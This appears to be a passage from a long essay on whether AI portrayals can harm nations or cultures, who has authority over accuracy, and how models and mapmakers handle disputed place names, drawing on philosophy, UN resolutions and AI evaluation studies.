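Even if the victims are individual Koreans, their wounded pride may not count as harm. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harm from offense in *Harm to Others* (1984) and *Offense to Others* (1985). In the sense he thinks matters for criminal law, harming someone means wrongfully setting back their interests, the things they have a stake in, such as health, income or reputation. Offending someone means causing them an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, shame or anger, which usually passes without affecting their interests.

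Feinberg allows the law to restrict some offensive conduct, but only after weighing how serious the offence is against how reasonable the conduct is. Offence is more serious if it is intense, lasting and widely felt, and less serious if people could easily have avoided it. To judge how reasonable the conduct is, he considers how valuable it is, whether it was spiteful, and whether the person had other ways of doing the same thing.

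A Korean who is angered by seeing "Takeshima" on a screen has been offended rather than harmed, because they can close the page with their health, income and rights intact. The translation of "kimchi" is useful and wasn't meant as an insult, but many Koreans are angry about it, and Google could easily write *xinqi* instead. Feinberg's test was made for legislators, but it gives a company a decent reason to change the word without having to call it a harm. The name of the islets is harder to settle, because a change that pleased Korean readers would annoy Japanese ones.

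The Human Rights Committee is similarly wary of punishing insults to national honour. It has expressed concern about laws against disrespect for flags and symbols, and says that insulting a public figure does not by itself justify a penalty.

One answer to Feinberg's distinction is that some portrayals do set back people's interests. If an image of a nation as criminal makes landlords turn its citizens away, those people lose homes as well as pride. Feinberg also recognised "profound offence", such as that caused by desecrating a corpse, where people are upset because they think the act is wrong and would think so even if they hadn't witnessed it. A chatbot that calls the "comfort women" volunteers could cause this kind of offence, and the claim also attacks the reputation of women who testified. It's hard to see how either argument could apply to an error about pickled cabbage.

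### Whose version of the culture?

Saying that someone has misrepresented a culture implies that a correct version exists, and the version that prevails is often the one held by those in power. The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, argues in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997) that nationalists tend to treat the values of dominant groups as the nation's tradition. Indian women who criticise the treatment of women then hear that they have become Westernised, as though their objections couldn't also be Indian. Colonial writers made a similar mistake by treating *sati*, the burning of widows, as typical of India, although only some communities practised it.

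K. Anthony Appiah raised a related worry in a reply to Taylor, printed with the essay in *Multiculturalism* (Taylor, Appiah and colleagues, 1994). Public recognition of an identity tends to come with a script for how people with that identity should behave. Someone who escapes contempt for being black or gay may then have to be black or gay in the approved way. Appiah also doubted that a group's wish to survive entitles it to shape later generations, who should be free to live differently.

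The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* lists this sort of worry among the standard criticisms of recognition theory, under essentialism and the reification of identity. AI research is open to the same worry. Banerjee uses languages as stand-ins for cultures, so his "Arabic culture" covers both Moroccans and Iraqis. If a developer changed a model to fit one official account of South Indian mornings, the model might describe the tea drinker in Chennai even less accurately.

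Defenders of cultural rights can reply that the same rights protect dissenters. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that people may choose whether to identify with a community and may change their minds, that minorities have a right to their own culture, and that "cultures have no fixed borders". Taylor says a society with collective goals must guarantee fundamental rights and respect people who don't share those goals.

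This reply is sound, but it weakens the nation's complaint. If minorities have the same kind of claim as the nation, and dissenters have claims against both, then a government can't demand that a model present one way of life as the country's own.

### "Defamation of religions"

If nations had a right not to be injured, governments would be the most likely to invoke it, and some would use it against their critics. Taylor noticed how sensitive closed societies are to findings by groups such as Amnesty International. If a bad portrayal can injure a nation, the government of a closed society can present a report about its prisons as an attack on its people.

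Something similar happened at the UN over religion between 1999 and 2011. *Defamation of Religion* (Blitt, 2011) traces it to a proposal Pakistan made on behalf of what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a bloc of 57 states. Pakistan asked the UN's human rights commission to call on states to combat hatred, discrimination and intimidation directed at Islam. Germany objected that the draft ignored other religions. The two sides agreed on a resolution called "Defamation of religions", and Germany, speaking for the European Union, said EU members attached no legal meaning to the word "defamation". UN bodies then passed nearly twenty resolutions and ordered nearly thirty reports on the subject without defining the term.

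The UN Human Rights Council's *Combating defamation of religions* (2010) shows how the campaign combined concern for believers with concern for religions themselves. Much of the text is about believers. The Council deplored assaults on them, expressed concern about the profiling of Muslims after 11 September 2001, and condemned a ban on building minarets, which Swiss voters had approved a few months earlier. But it also called the defamation of religions "a serious affront to human dignity", and urged states to protect people from the hatred and coercion that it said resulted. The argument depended on a link between insulting a religion and mistreating its followers, which the Council mainly asserted, though it also cited a UN report on a "possible correlation".

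According to UN Watch's *"Defamation of Religion" Passes Human Rights Council*, Pakistan's delegate also accused Western countries of "imperial hubris" for enforcing their own values as universal ones.

Critics objected to the idea and to its likely use. JURIST's *UN human rights body adopts resolution urging defamation of religion laws* (2009) reports their argument that individuals can be defamed but concepts and beliefs can't. Blitt agrees, and adds that in practice such bans protect only the version of Islam that a government approves. Some opposition came from the Middle East. In a joint statement, *Human Rights Council* (CIHRS, 2009), the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 warned that the resolutions undermined free expression, freedom of religion and equality. The IRLA's *UN Drops Controversial "Defamation of Religion" Resolution* describes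 a widespread view that the resolutions helped legitimize Pakistan's blasphemy laws.

Support for the UN resolutions on defamation of religions declined after 2006, when the IRLA puts the peak at 111 votes in the General Assembly. According to FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council, resolution on defamation of religions*, the Council's 2009 resolution passed by 23 votes to 11, with 13 abstentions. A year later the vote was 20 to 17, with 8 abstentions. China voted in favour, Japan abstained and South Korea voted against. In the General Assembly's human rights committee, the majority fell from 26 votes in 2009 to 12 in 2010, according to ISHR, a Geneva organisation that follows UN meetings.

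In March 2011 the OIC set the campaign aside, and the Council adopted a different text, Resolution 16/18, without a vote. *Islamic bloc drops UN drive on defaming religion*, a news report reposted by the Middle East Forum, described this as a shift from "protecting beliefs to protecting believers". The new resolution condemned advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence against people. Later that year the Human Rights Committee declared blasphemy laws incompatible with its treaty, except where they meet the strict conditions for banning incitement. Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General reaffirmed this incompatibility that year.

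Blitt doubted that the campaign was over, because Resolution 16/18 never rejected the idea that a religion can be defamed, and the OIC described the resolution as merely an alternative approach. He feared that governments would keep punishing critics and call it a fight against incitement.

The precedent is a strong argument against any law that would punish people or companies for defaming a nation. The victim would again be undefined, and a government would again decide what counted as an insult. The Human Rights Committee also considers that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with its treaty, which would rule out most attempts to enforce one account of the past.

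This objection counts less against complaints like Seo's. He asked a company to change two words and did not ask a court to punish anyone. His claims can also be partly checked, unlike religious doctrine, since anyone can find out how kimchi and *paocai* differ. And the misuse of an idea doesn't prove that the idea is empty. Politicians often abuse ordinary defamation law to silence journalists, but people still have reputations to lose.

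### If only individuals count, and if groups do too

Suppose only individuals can be harmed. Anyone who says a model has harmed a nation must then be able to point to people it harmed, such as a survivor it called a liar or users it serves badly. Even if it harmed no one, the developer should still fix a false answer, as it would fix the wrong date for a battle. A government could complain on behalf of people who had suffered, but its own embarrassment wouldn't count as a harm. Some flattering errors would be worse than insulting ones, because a model that hides a massacre to the benefit of the nation's reputation wrongs the victims' families.

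Suppose instead that groups can be harmed as well. A group could then be harmed without any member noticing, as when a small community's stories gradually drift toward foreign conventions, so a lack of individual complaints wouldn't prove that no harm had occurred. Developers would have a reason to care whether a language still has speakers in fifty years, as well as whether today's speakers like the product. But minorities within each nation would have the same kind of claim. Someone would also have to speak for the group, and its members may disagree about who.

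## Who has the authority to say what is accurate?

When members of a group disagree about who speaks for it, they will probably also disagree about which descriptions of it are accurate. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) give this as one of three reasons not to make accuracy the standard for how AI systems portray people. They agree that false portrayals can be deeply harmful and that an error can be a useful warning sign. But they think a more accurate model could still be unjust, and that developers should ask whether a portrayal is just.

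### Three arguments against accuracy

To check a description of a group, a developer has to decide who belongs to the group and which customs define it. Migration and disagreements among members keep changing the answers, so any "accurate" description favours one version of the group over others. Collecting more opinions doesn't remove the choice, because developers who train a model on people's ratings usually average them into a single score, however varied the raters are. Engelmann and Susser worry that members who don't recognise themselves in the resulting description will feel pressure to conform to it.

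Even if everyone agreed on the boundaries, the question of who has authority would remain. The usual remedy is to ask the people being described. Engelmann and Susser support this, but point out that the company still chooses whom to invite, what they may discuss and whether their views change anything.

Even an accurate portrayal can help keep people in a lower position. Engelmann and Susser cite Safiya Noble's 2013 finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce, but they may have strengthened the idea that women belong in the less prestigious job.

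This last argument works better for pictures than for statements. Someone who searches for pictures of "doctors" isn't asking what proportion of them are men, so a search engine can show more women without asserting anything false. But a chatbot that told users most American doctors in 2013 were women would be wrong. Engelmann and Susser accept that inaccuracy has a downside, and say that any case for inaccurate but helpful outputs would have to consider reliability and trust.

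The argument about boundaries also has limits. The claim "no South Indian drinks coffee" is false on any sensible definition of "South Indian", even though it may be impossible to say exactly who counts as one.

### Fraser's test

As an alternative, Engelmann and Susser turn to Nancy Fraser, the philosopher who treats misrecognition as damage to people's social standing. Her standard is *participatory parity*, meaning that society should allow all its adult members "to interact with one another as peers". For this, people need enough money and other resources, and institutions must not treat some kinds of people as worth less than others. Fraser gives the example of a black Wall Street banker who has the resources but is still treated as worth less when he can't get a taxi to stop.

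A group that demands recognition must show that prevailing values deny its members equal standing with other people, and that meeting its demand wouldn't lower anyone's standing, including that of its own members. Same-sex couples excluded from marriage can meet both conditions, but a religious minority that wants respect for a practice that subordinates women fails the second.

Powerful members of a culture tend to define it for everyone else, and the second condition helps with this problem. If male elders ask a developer to describe a custom that keeps women out of public life as their people's way of life, the elders' seniority doesn't settle whether that description is accurate.

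But under Fraser's standard, someone must still decide whether a portrayal damages people's standing, and people can disagree about that as much as they do about the portrayal. Fraser accepts this, and says that people can't apply her standard with a metric or decision procedure and have to work it out through public argument. That is reasonable for a marriage law, which a parliament may debate for years, but less so for a chatbot, which has to answer in seconds.

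It is also unclear how the standard applies between countries. A Korean in Seoul is unlikely to lose equal standing with her neighbours because a translation program writes "Takeshima". Koreans living in Japan might have a better case.

### The case for accuracy

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, take nearly the opposite view. They want developers to train models to solve users' problems competently, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. They call these limits a "floor" that no population's preferences can override. They include accuracy in the floor because it is "answerable to reality". Views about gender roles or bribery can't be checked against reality in this way, so a developer who wanted to represent them could only add up people's preferences.

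Their main worry is that people often reward false answers. For example, surveys in rich countries have found that the typical respondent underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated. If such respondents rated a model's answers, the model could learn their mistake.

Kazeev and Phan still want models to adapt to local conventions and to reasonable differences over things like how much a career should depend on family. They concede that their minimum standard comes from a particular tradition, but argue that where it comes from matters less than whether something other than people's preferences can show that an answer is wrong.

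Someone must still decide what belongs in which category. Kazeev and Phan would let models follow local date formats and diets, but not local units of measurement, because imperial units are "an offense against science and common sense". This is presumably a joke, but it also shows two people writing their own preference into a rule about everyone's preferences.

A larger difficulty is that tests of accuracy need a *reference answer*, an answer counted as correct. Kazeev and Phan suggest measuring accuracy by forecasting scores and by whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Forecasts can be checked against later events. No future event will settle whether Japan's 1910 treaty with Korea was void, so somebody has to write the reference answer to that question.

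Each view works for some of the four kinds of statement distinguished earlier. For settled facts, Kazeev and Phan are clearly right. People can establish that Nigeria has a coast without a theory of social standing, and Engelmann and Susser don't suggest otherwise.

Claims about practice don't fit Kazeev and Phan's division as neatly. Whether "People here eat this for breakfast" is true depends on what people eat, but adding up their answers is one way to get it right. That requires deciding whom to count, which brings back the problem of boundaries.

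A contested account mixes claims that evidence can settle, such as who signed a treaty, with judgements about law or blame. Fraser's test may help a developer notice whose experience an account leaves out, but it can't establish what happened. A story that hid a massacre would be false even if it made it easier for the killers' descendants to live as equals among their neighbours.

People can't settle a dispute over a name by appealing to accuracy. Kazeev and Phan would probably treat the choice of name as a local convention, while Fraser's test would be whether the choice lowers anyone's standing.

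The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. A model should assert only what is accurate, but that still leaves many true things it could mention and many ways it could picture a doctor. Fraser's question is useful for choosing among them.

### When a country stands in for a culture

Researchers who count what people do usually group the results by country. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) objects to this on anthropological grounds. National borders result from colonisation, politics and the movement of people and money, so they rarely contain a single way of life. People who live near a border may have more in common with those on the other side than with people in their own capital.

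AlKhamissi and colleagues reviewed about 20 tests of how well models handle culture and found that six treated countries as if they were cultures. One of these puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and another uses Arabic to stand for "Middle Eastern culture". The reviewers chose the tests by hand, so the review doesn't show how common the practice is. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites a broader survey of 105 tests, which found that the tests concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories.

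Suppose researchers ask 100 people in one country whether a certain dish is a breakfast food. Of the 70 northerners, 60 say yes. Of the 30 southerners, only 3 do. Since 63 of the 100 say yes, the researchers record that as the reference answer. It is wrong for 10 of the northerners (14%) and 27 of the southerners (90%). A model that gave the usual southern answer would be marked wrong, and a developer who trained a model on this test would teach it to give southerners an answer that is wrong for most of them.

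Separate reference answers for the two regions would reduce the number of people misdescribed from 37 to 13. The national answer also depends on how many people the researchers recruit in each place. If they had asked 50 northerners and 50 southerners with the same habits, about 48% would have said yes, and the reference answer would have been "no". The accurate answer is that most northerners eat the dish for breakfast and few southerners do, but a yes-or-no test can't record that.

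India provides a real case. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked people in five regions of the country the same 611 questions about everyday life. They recorded an answer for a region when at least four of its five participants agreed. These are some of the results:

| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the commonest gift to new parents? | Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |
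| When do shops most often offer discounts? | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| Which fabrics are lucky for celebrations? | Silk | Silk and cotton | No agreement | Silk | Silk |
| Are tinted car windows allowed? | No | No | No | No | No |

All five regions had an agreed answer to 132 of the questions, but the five answers matched on only 52 of these (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional.

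That conclusion is probably right for some subjects, but 39.4% overstates the differences. The researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as disagreement. Requiring five answers to match is also strict, and any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions that both could answer. Whether a country is the right unit can depend on the subject. All five regions gave the same answer to only 2 of the 109 questions about festivals and rituals, while agreement was highest on traffic and transport, where national rules apply.

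The study also tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a question named no region and the models had to choose between regional answers, they picked those from Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than chance. One part of the country stood in for the whole, as it does with the national answer in the breakfast example. Even when the question named a region, models gave a fully correct answer only 13% to 21% of the time, although most of their other answers were partly right.

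Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, add that a high score on such a test shows only that a model's answers resemble the test's list of facts. The people who chose those facts often don't explain why they matter. Orlowski et al. recommend having people from different cultural backgrounds judge how a model performs in a specific setting. This would suit a product made for one purpose, such as a clinic's chatbot, but a general-purpose model is used in too many settings for anyone to study them all this closely.

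Anthropologists have no obvious right to decide what is accurate. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) asks whether machine-learning researchers should have "interpretative sovereignty", the power to define other people's values. She admits that anthropologists once claimed something similar. They developed many of their most influential ideas while serving colonial administrations, and forced foreign categories on the peoples they studied. She argues that they have since spent most of a century examining those mistakes, and that AI developers haven't begun a similar examination.

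### Governments and historians

Governments are natural candidates because they already decide what schools teach. Farida Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on cultural rights, an independent expert, discusses the risks of giving them this authority in *Report of the Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights* (2013). She distinguishes events, which can be proved, even in court, from narratives, which are viewpoints and always partial. Two sides may agree on every fact and still disagree about who was right.

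Governments tend to want a narrative that flatters the nation. Shaheed describes how they leave out or justify massacres, slavery and conquest, give most of the space to victories, and favour historians they can rely on. She especially criticises countries that approve only one history textbook, because this gives one narrative a monopoly. Her concern also applies to a chatbot that most of a country's pupils use, whoever makes it.

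Governments can obstruct even a modest attempt to include both sides in a history book. The Peace Research Institute in the Middle East, which Palestinian and Israeli researchers founded in 1998, decided that the two peoples couldn't yet agree on a common history of the twentieth century. Its textbook therefore has three columns: an Israeli narrative, a Palestinian one, and a blank column for students' own thoughts. At the time of Shaheed's report, the education ministries hadn't approved the book, so schools on either side couldn't use it openly. Approval would have let pupils read the other side's account without requiring either ministry to accept that account as true.

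Historians can do better work when governments don't interfere. Between 2006 and 2011, teams of French and German historians published three volumes of a joint textbook, *Histoire/Geschichte*, with the same account in both languages. According to Shaheed, they agreed on even the most controversial events in the two countries' shared past, while still showing pupils different perspectives. It seems fair to treat an account as reliable when historians from countries that fought several wars against each other can agree on it.

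This success depended on conditions that many countries lack. France and Germany both had a large, well-developed historical profession. In south-eastern Europe, where historians had fewer resources and a reputation for serving political agendas, a similar project compared textbooks from 12 countries and then published four volumes of original sources in nine languages, rather than attempting a common account. The volumes show each event from the perspectives of the countries involved.

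When historians fail, it is typically because they depend on whoever pays or promotes them. Shaheed recalls that in the former Yugoslavia, the official purpose of an academic paper was to help develop a "self-managed and non-aligned" Yugoslav community. It isn't always easy to tell who is independent. Shaheed's list of organisations that promote dialogue about textbooks includes the Northeast Asian History Foundation, which the South Korean government established.

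The three textbook projects also suggest how a chatbot could treat a contested account. If historians from the countries involved have agreed, it can give the agreed version. If they haven't, it can describe the sources or set out the rival narratives and say whose they are. Presenting the narratives side by side would create false balance if the evidence contradicted one of them. Deciding which situation applies requires someone who knows the scholarship, so it matters that Ortu and colleagues wrote their reference accounts without a historian.

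### Community members and local experts

People who live in a place know things about it that no archive contains. The *TALES* annotators and the participants in Madhusudan and colleagues' study drew on such knowledge. The characteristic failure of this approach, which that study's method shows, is that a few people end up representing millions.

Each Indian region had five participants, recruited through an online research platform. If 60% of a region's people follow a custom, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least four out of five randomly chosen people will follow it. A custom that 40% don't follow could therefore easily enter the test as the region's answer. Online volunteers also aren't a random sample, and are probably younger and more urban than their neighbours. A larger sample would help, as would publishing the percentages instead of a single answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues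 recommend that tests record disagreements as information about a culture, and let communities say which disagreements matter.

Panels of local experts make more sense for subjects that most residents know little about, such as election law or a truth commission's findings. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) used such panels in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* to assess the free versions of eight chatbots in 15 countries in 2025. For each of 30 topics, such as the Argentine dictatorship or the British health service, one set of experts wrote or checked a short description. A second set used the description for orientation and scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone, so nobody judged answers against their own text.

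The chatbots did quite well, averaging 3.75 to 4.38 for factuality across countries. Balance was weaker, with the lowest averages in Peru (3.38), France and India (both 3.50). It was also the main weakness on historical memory and corruption, but these subjects scored only slightly lower overall than social policy (3.98 against 4.13).

Experts noticed omissions that a general reader would probably miss. Several chatbots explained French secularism as a constitutional principle without mentioning the laws that made it controversial, including the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on covering the face. The answers weren't false, but a reader would have learned little about why the French argue over secularism.

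The overall score isn't a measure of accuracy, because factuality counts for only a quarter of it. Neutrality and tone count for half, so a vague answer can score well by being inoffensive. Dragomir and colleagues themselves complain that chatbots reduced bitter conflicts to "tensions" and "complex legacies".

When expert panels fail, it is typically because the experts bring a shared outlook to questions that expertise can't settle. Dragomir and colleagues admit that a different panel might have scored neutrality or balance differently, especially on subjects such as caste or secularism. One of their topics, about the former Indonesian president Joko Widodo, is called "Jokowi clinging to power". The evaluators asked the chatbots neutrally worded questions, but Widodo's supporters might not trust the neutrality scores of a panel that uses this label.

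### Courts and parliaments

Some parliaments have passed *memory laws*, which protect an official account of the past, often by making it a crime to deny certain atrocities. Judges then have to apply these laws. The best-known test of such a law concerns the Ottoman Empire's deportation and massacre of Armenians beginning in 1915, which most historians of the subject regard as genocide but the Turkish government does not.

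Doğu Perinçek, the leader of a small Turkish party, said in Switzerland in 2005 that the "Armenian genocide" was "an international lie". Switzerland had made it a crime to deny any genocide, and a court in Lausanne convicted him in 2007. He appealed and asked for an investigation into the state of research and historians' views, but the appeal court dismissed his case. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Swiss courts treated the Armenian genocide as a proven historical fact, like the genocide of the Jews.

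In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights found, by ten votes to seven, that the conviction had violated Perinçek's freedom of expression (Voorhoof, 2015, *Case Law, Strasbourg*). According to the court's press release, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the judges didn't have to decide whether the massacres were genocide, and had no authority to make a binding ruling on it. They accepted that the right to respect for private life protected the dignity and identity of Armenians living today. But they found that Perinçek had spoken about a matter of public interest without calling for hatred or violence, and that a criminal conviction went too far.

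The judges treated Holocaust denial differently. They had always presumed it could be seen as incitement to racial hatred, and considered it especially dangerous in countries that had experienced Nazi rule. Nobody had argued that Switzerland had a comparable link to the events of 1915. This may be a sensible way to decide when to punish someone, but it makes the answer depend on a country's past as well as on what happened to the victims.

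Courts answer legal questions, and people often mistake the answers for historical ones. Neither Perinçek's conviction nor his later victory affected whether his claim was accurate, so a chatbot that cited the European judgment as evidence against the genocide would be misusing it. Courts are more useful when they hear evidence about a particular event, such as the alleged killing of prisoners by soldiers in a certain village, because both sides can then challenge the witnesses and documents.

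Another weakness of parliaments is that a majority can vote for an account of history without examining any evidence. The European judges noted that some countries do not punish the denial of historical events, some punish only Holocaust denial or the denial of Nazi and communist crimes, and some punish denial of any genocide. A model that relied on the law for its history would have to give different accounts in different countries.

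Kazeev and Phan suggest that when such a law forbids mentioning something, the developer should omit as little as the law allows and tell users about the restriction wherever that is legal. A law that compels a model to assert something false is worse, because no honest answer can satisfy it. If refusing to discuss the subject is also illegal, the developer has to obey or leave the country. This advice protects accuracy only if the developer already knows which account is false, so it can't replace historians' judgment.

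### Open editing communities

Wikipedia is the obvious example of a community that anyone can join. Its editors have to cite published sources, and they argue about articles in public, so readers can see what they disagree about. A stranger with a good source can correct Wikipedia more easily than any of the other candidates.

But openness doesn't bring in everyone. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that the users of Wikipedia, Reddit and X are mostly Western, male and urban, and that tests built from these sites inherit that slant. Wikipedia's language editions can also disagree, as their articles on the Battle of Posada did. The typical failure is that whoever chooses to edit decides what readers see, and a little-known subject may have only a few editors.

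Wikipedia is also a poor independent check on language models, because they are trained on it. If a model repeats an error from an article, a test based on that article will count the error as correct.

### Which judge for which statement?

For settled facts, the evidence matters more than the person presenting it. Anyone with an atlas could correct the US State Department's map of Africa. Open editing works well for such facts, because a wrong date is easy to challenge and few people have a reason to defend it. When the evidence is in archives or takes special training to interpret, historians and other specialists should check it. A government is a good source on its own official acts, such as when a law took effect, but someone else should check what it says about its conduct.

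The people who follow a custom, or choose not to, are the best judges of claims about what people actually do. Researchers should survey enough of them, in enough places, to report how answers vary by region, age or religion. A government has no special knowledge of what people eat for breakfast, and a few experts from the capital may not know either. When researchers can't afford a proper survey, "some people in the south do this" is a better answer than a confident statement about the whole country.

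Historians should judge contested accounts, preferably historians from every country involved who are free to publish what their governments dislike. If they agree, a government's objection is worth reporting but shouldn't change the conclusion. If they don't, a model should explain what they disagree about and how strong the evidence is on each side. Survivors and their families should also have a say. They witnessed some of the events and may notice that an account has left them out, although being a victim doesn't make someone an expert on why a war began. Local expert panels can help check whether a model has reported all this fairly, if they include people who disagree with each other.

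When a place's name is disputed, none of the candidate authorities can determine which name is accurate. Governments can state which name they use, and local people can say what they call the place, but neither can make a different name false. Someone still has to choose which name a model writes, and they will have to base that choice on something other than accuracy.

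## What should a model call a disputed place?

A place name can take a side even when it doesn't mention a country. The characters for "Dokdo" mean "solitary island", and those for "Takeshima" mean "bamboo island". The names came to stand for positions because each government uses its own name when it claims the islets.

Many seas are named after countries, which can cause disputes. Japan and most English speakers call the water between Korea and Japan the Sea of Japan. South Korea calls it the East Sea, and argues that the other name became standard on international charts while Japan ruled Korea and Koreans could not object. Japan replies that European mapmakers had already settled on "Sea of Japan" by the early nineteenth century. Both could be right, which would leave the question of whether an old convention should be kept when a country that had no say in it objects.

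The Persian Gulf lies between Iran and several Arab states. Greek geographers used a version of that name about two thousand years ago, but Arab governments have preferred "Arabian Gulf" since the mid-twentieth century. Iran sees the newer name as an attempt to deny its place in the region's history.

The dispute over the Gulf of Mexico's name began on 20 January 2025, when President Trump ordered American agencies to call it the "Gulf of America". The order applied to the US continental shelf, up to the maritime boundary with Mexico and Cuba, and did not change any country's territory. Using the old name still became a political act, and the White House barred Associated Press reporters from some events because the news agency continued to use "Gulf of Mexico" as the main name.

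Google's policy was to show map users in each country involved that country's official name, and to show both names to users everywhere else. Americans saw "Gulf of America", Mexicans saw "Gulf of Mexico", and people in most other countries saw the old name with the new one in brackets. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, objected that Google was applying the American name to the whole gulf, including waters where the United States has no authority. In May 2025 she announced that Mexico had sued Google, without saying where. It is unclear whether a court has since ruled.

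### The international rules

The United Nations has no general power to name places. UNRIC's *Who decides what places are called?*, an explainer from a UN information centre, says that countries decide the official names within their own territory, but that no single country can decide the official name of a sea or gulf that extends beyond it. A new national name doesn't automatically change what the UN writes. The UN also hasn't always adopted the names that appear in its documents, because it may keep the wording of a member state's letter.

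The main rule for shared places is Resolution III/20, which a UN conference on geographical names adopted in 1977. Under the resolution, countries that share a feature but use different names for it should try to agree on one. If they fail, international maps should accept each country's name. Accepting only some of the names would be "inconsistent in principle as well as inexpedient in practice", according to the resolution. A mapmaker may still leave one out for technical reasons, such as a map being too small.

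The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), through which governments coordinate their sea charts, has a similar rule, quoted by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for shared features such as a bay, strait, channel or archipelago. If the countries have different official languages and can't agree on one name, charts should carry the name in each language, as in "English Channel/La Manche".

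These rules seem to support South Korea, but governments disagree about whether they cover a large sea. The UN resolution applies to features "under the sovereignty of more than one country" or "divided among two or more countries". A country's sovereignty normally ends 12 nautical miles from its coast, so much of the water between Korea and Japan is under no country's sovereignty. Japan says the resolution therefore doesn't apply.

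*Implementation of Resolution III/20 on Geographical Features beyond a Single Sovereignty* (Choi, 2000) gives the South Korean reply. Choi, a diplomat, argued that countries can also "divide" a sea by dividing jurisdiction over it, as they do with fishing and seabed rights further from shore. In January 1998, delegates drafted a separate resolution for seas beyond any sovereignty, but it failed because one member state, which Choi doesn't name, objected strongly. Choi proposed trying again if governments still disagreed, which suggests that the existing resolution doesn't clearly cover the case.

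On South Korea's reading of the resolution, international maps should also accept "Gulf of America" alongside "Gulf of Mexico", because the United States, Mexico and Cuba share the gulf and don't agree on its name. On Japan's reading, the resolution doesn't apply to either body of water, and established usage favours "Sea of Japan" and "Gulf of Mexico". A government that wants "East Sea" on every map but not "Gulf of America" needs another argument, such as how long people have used each name.

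### Replacing names with numbers

The IHO eventually stopped trying to choose a name. Its book *Limits of Oceans and Seas* (S-23), first published in 1928 and last revised in 1953, gives only "Sea of Japan". A working group began revising the book in 2009 but failed, mainly because of "political and diplomatic lobbying by some of its members", according to a report to the United Nations on the IHO's work. Member states dropped the revision in 2012.

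The IHO (2020) later proposed to its members a digital dataset, S-130, that would identify sea areas by "unique numerical identifiers only". Both governments presented the result as a success. The Diplomat (2020) reported that South Korea's foreign ministry said S-23 was no longer a valid standard, while Japan's government said the printed version would keep "Sea of Japan". In Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Claims "IHO Paper Map Retains 'Sea of Japan'"*, Japan's foreign minister made the same point about paper charts and added that the numbers would apply to every sea.

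Under the final agreement, S-23 stays available as a record of how charts developed from analogue to digital, according to Asia Business Daily. The agreement also allows for guidelines on displaying other information about each area. The IHO (2023) instructed the team building the dataset to use only numbers. Its members adopted S-130 in Monaco in April 2026 (The Korea Times, 2026).

Numbers work for a ship's navigation software, which only has to distinguish one area from the next, but a newspaper or a chatbot still has to use a name that its readers recognise. The IHO has withdrawn its support for one name without endorsing another.

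Mapmakers also have to decide which country to show disputed land in. OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, generally follows control on the ground. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories* therefore puts the Kuril Islands, which Japan partly claims, under Russia. It treats Taiwan as separate from China, on the grounds that Taiwan clearly controls its territory even though most countries don't formally recognise it. Volunteers can check control more easily than they can judge a legal claim, but the rule favours whichever country's army holds the land. It also doesn't help with naming a sea that several countries share.

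National Geographic (2025) varies names by type of map, so one map might show "Lisboa" and another "Lisbon". This works well because using the English name does not imply that England has a claim to the city.

### What models do

In an early test, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) asked models who owned 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list. Its dataset, BorderLines, has 726 multiple-choice questions in English and the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. One question is whether Ceuta, a city on the African coast, is a territory of Spain or Morocco.

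For 161 of the territories, the list identified one controlling country, and the researchers compared the models' answers with it. GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language, but 63.2% when asked in the other claimants' languages.

Instructions could widen or narrow this gap. The figures were 80.6% and 60.3% when the researchers told GPT-4 to answer as a citizen of the country associated with the question's language, and 74.6% and 67.7% when they told it to answer as a UN peacekeeper.

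The peacekeeper instruction made GPT-4's answers more consistent across languages on Crimea but less consistent on the Golan Heights. Without the instruction, GPT-4 said Crimea was Russian when asked in Russian and Ukrainian when asked in Ukrainian. With it, GPT-4 answered "Ukraine" in both languages. On the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian, GPT-4 had answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, but the instruction changed the Arabic answer to "Syria".

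GPT-4 is now old, and the question was ambiguous. "Is the Golan Heights a territory of Israel or Syria?" could be about who governs it or who has the legal right to it. A model could give different answers in two languages because it interpreted the question differently, even if it had learned the same facts in both. The researchers avoided calling their score "accuracy" because the territories are disputed.

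#### South China Sea claims

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mostly newer models on disputes that involve China and the United States. One of the seven topics was China's territorial claims in the South China Sea. Models had to agree or disagree that these claims "rest more on legitimate sovereign rights than on unlawful expansion", and then do the same for the reverse statement. The researchers posed each version 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin.

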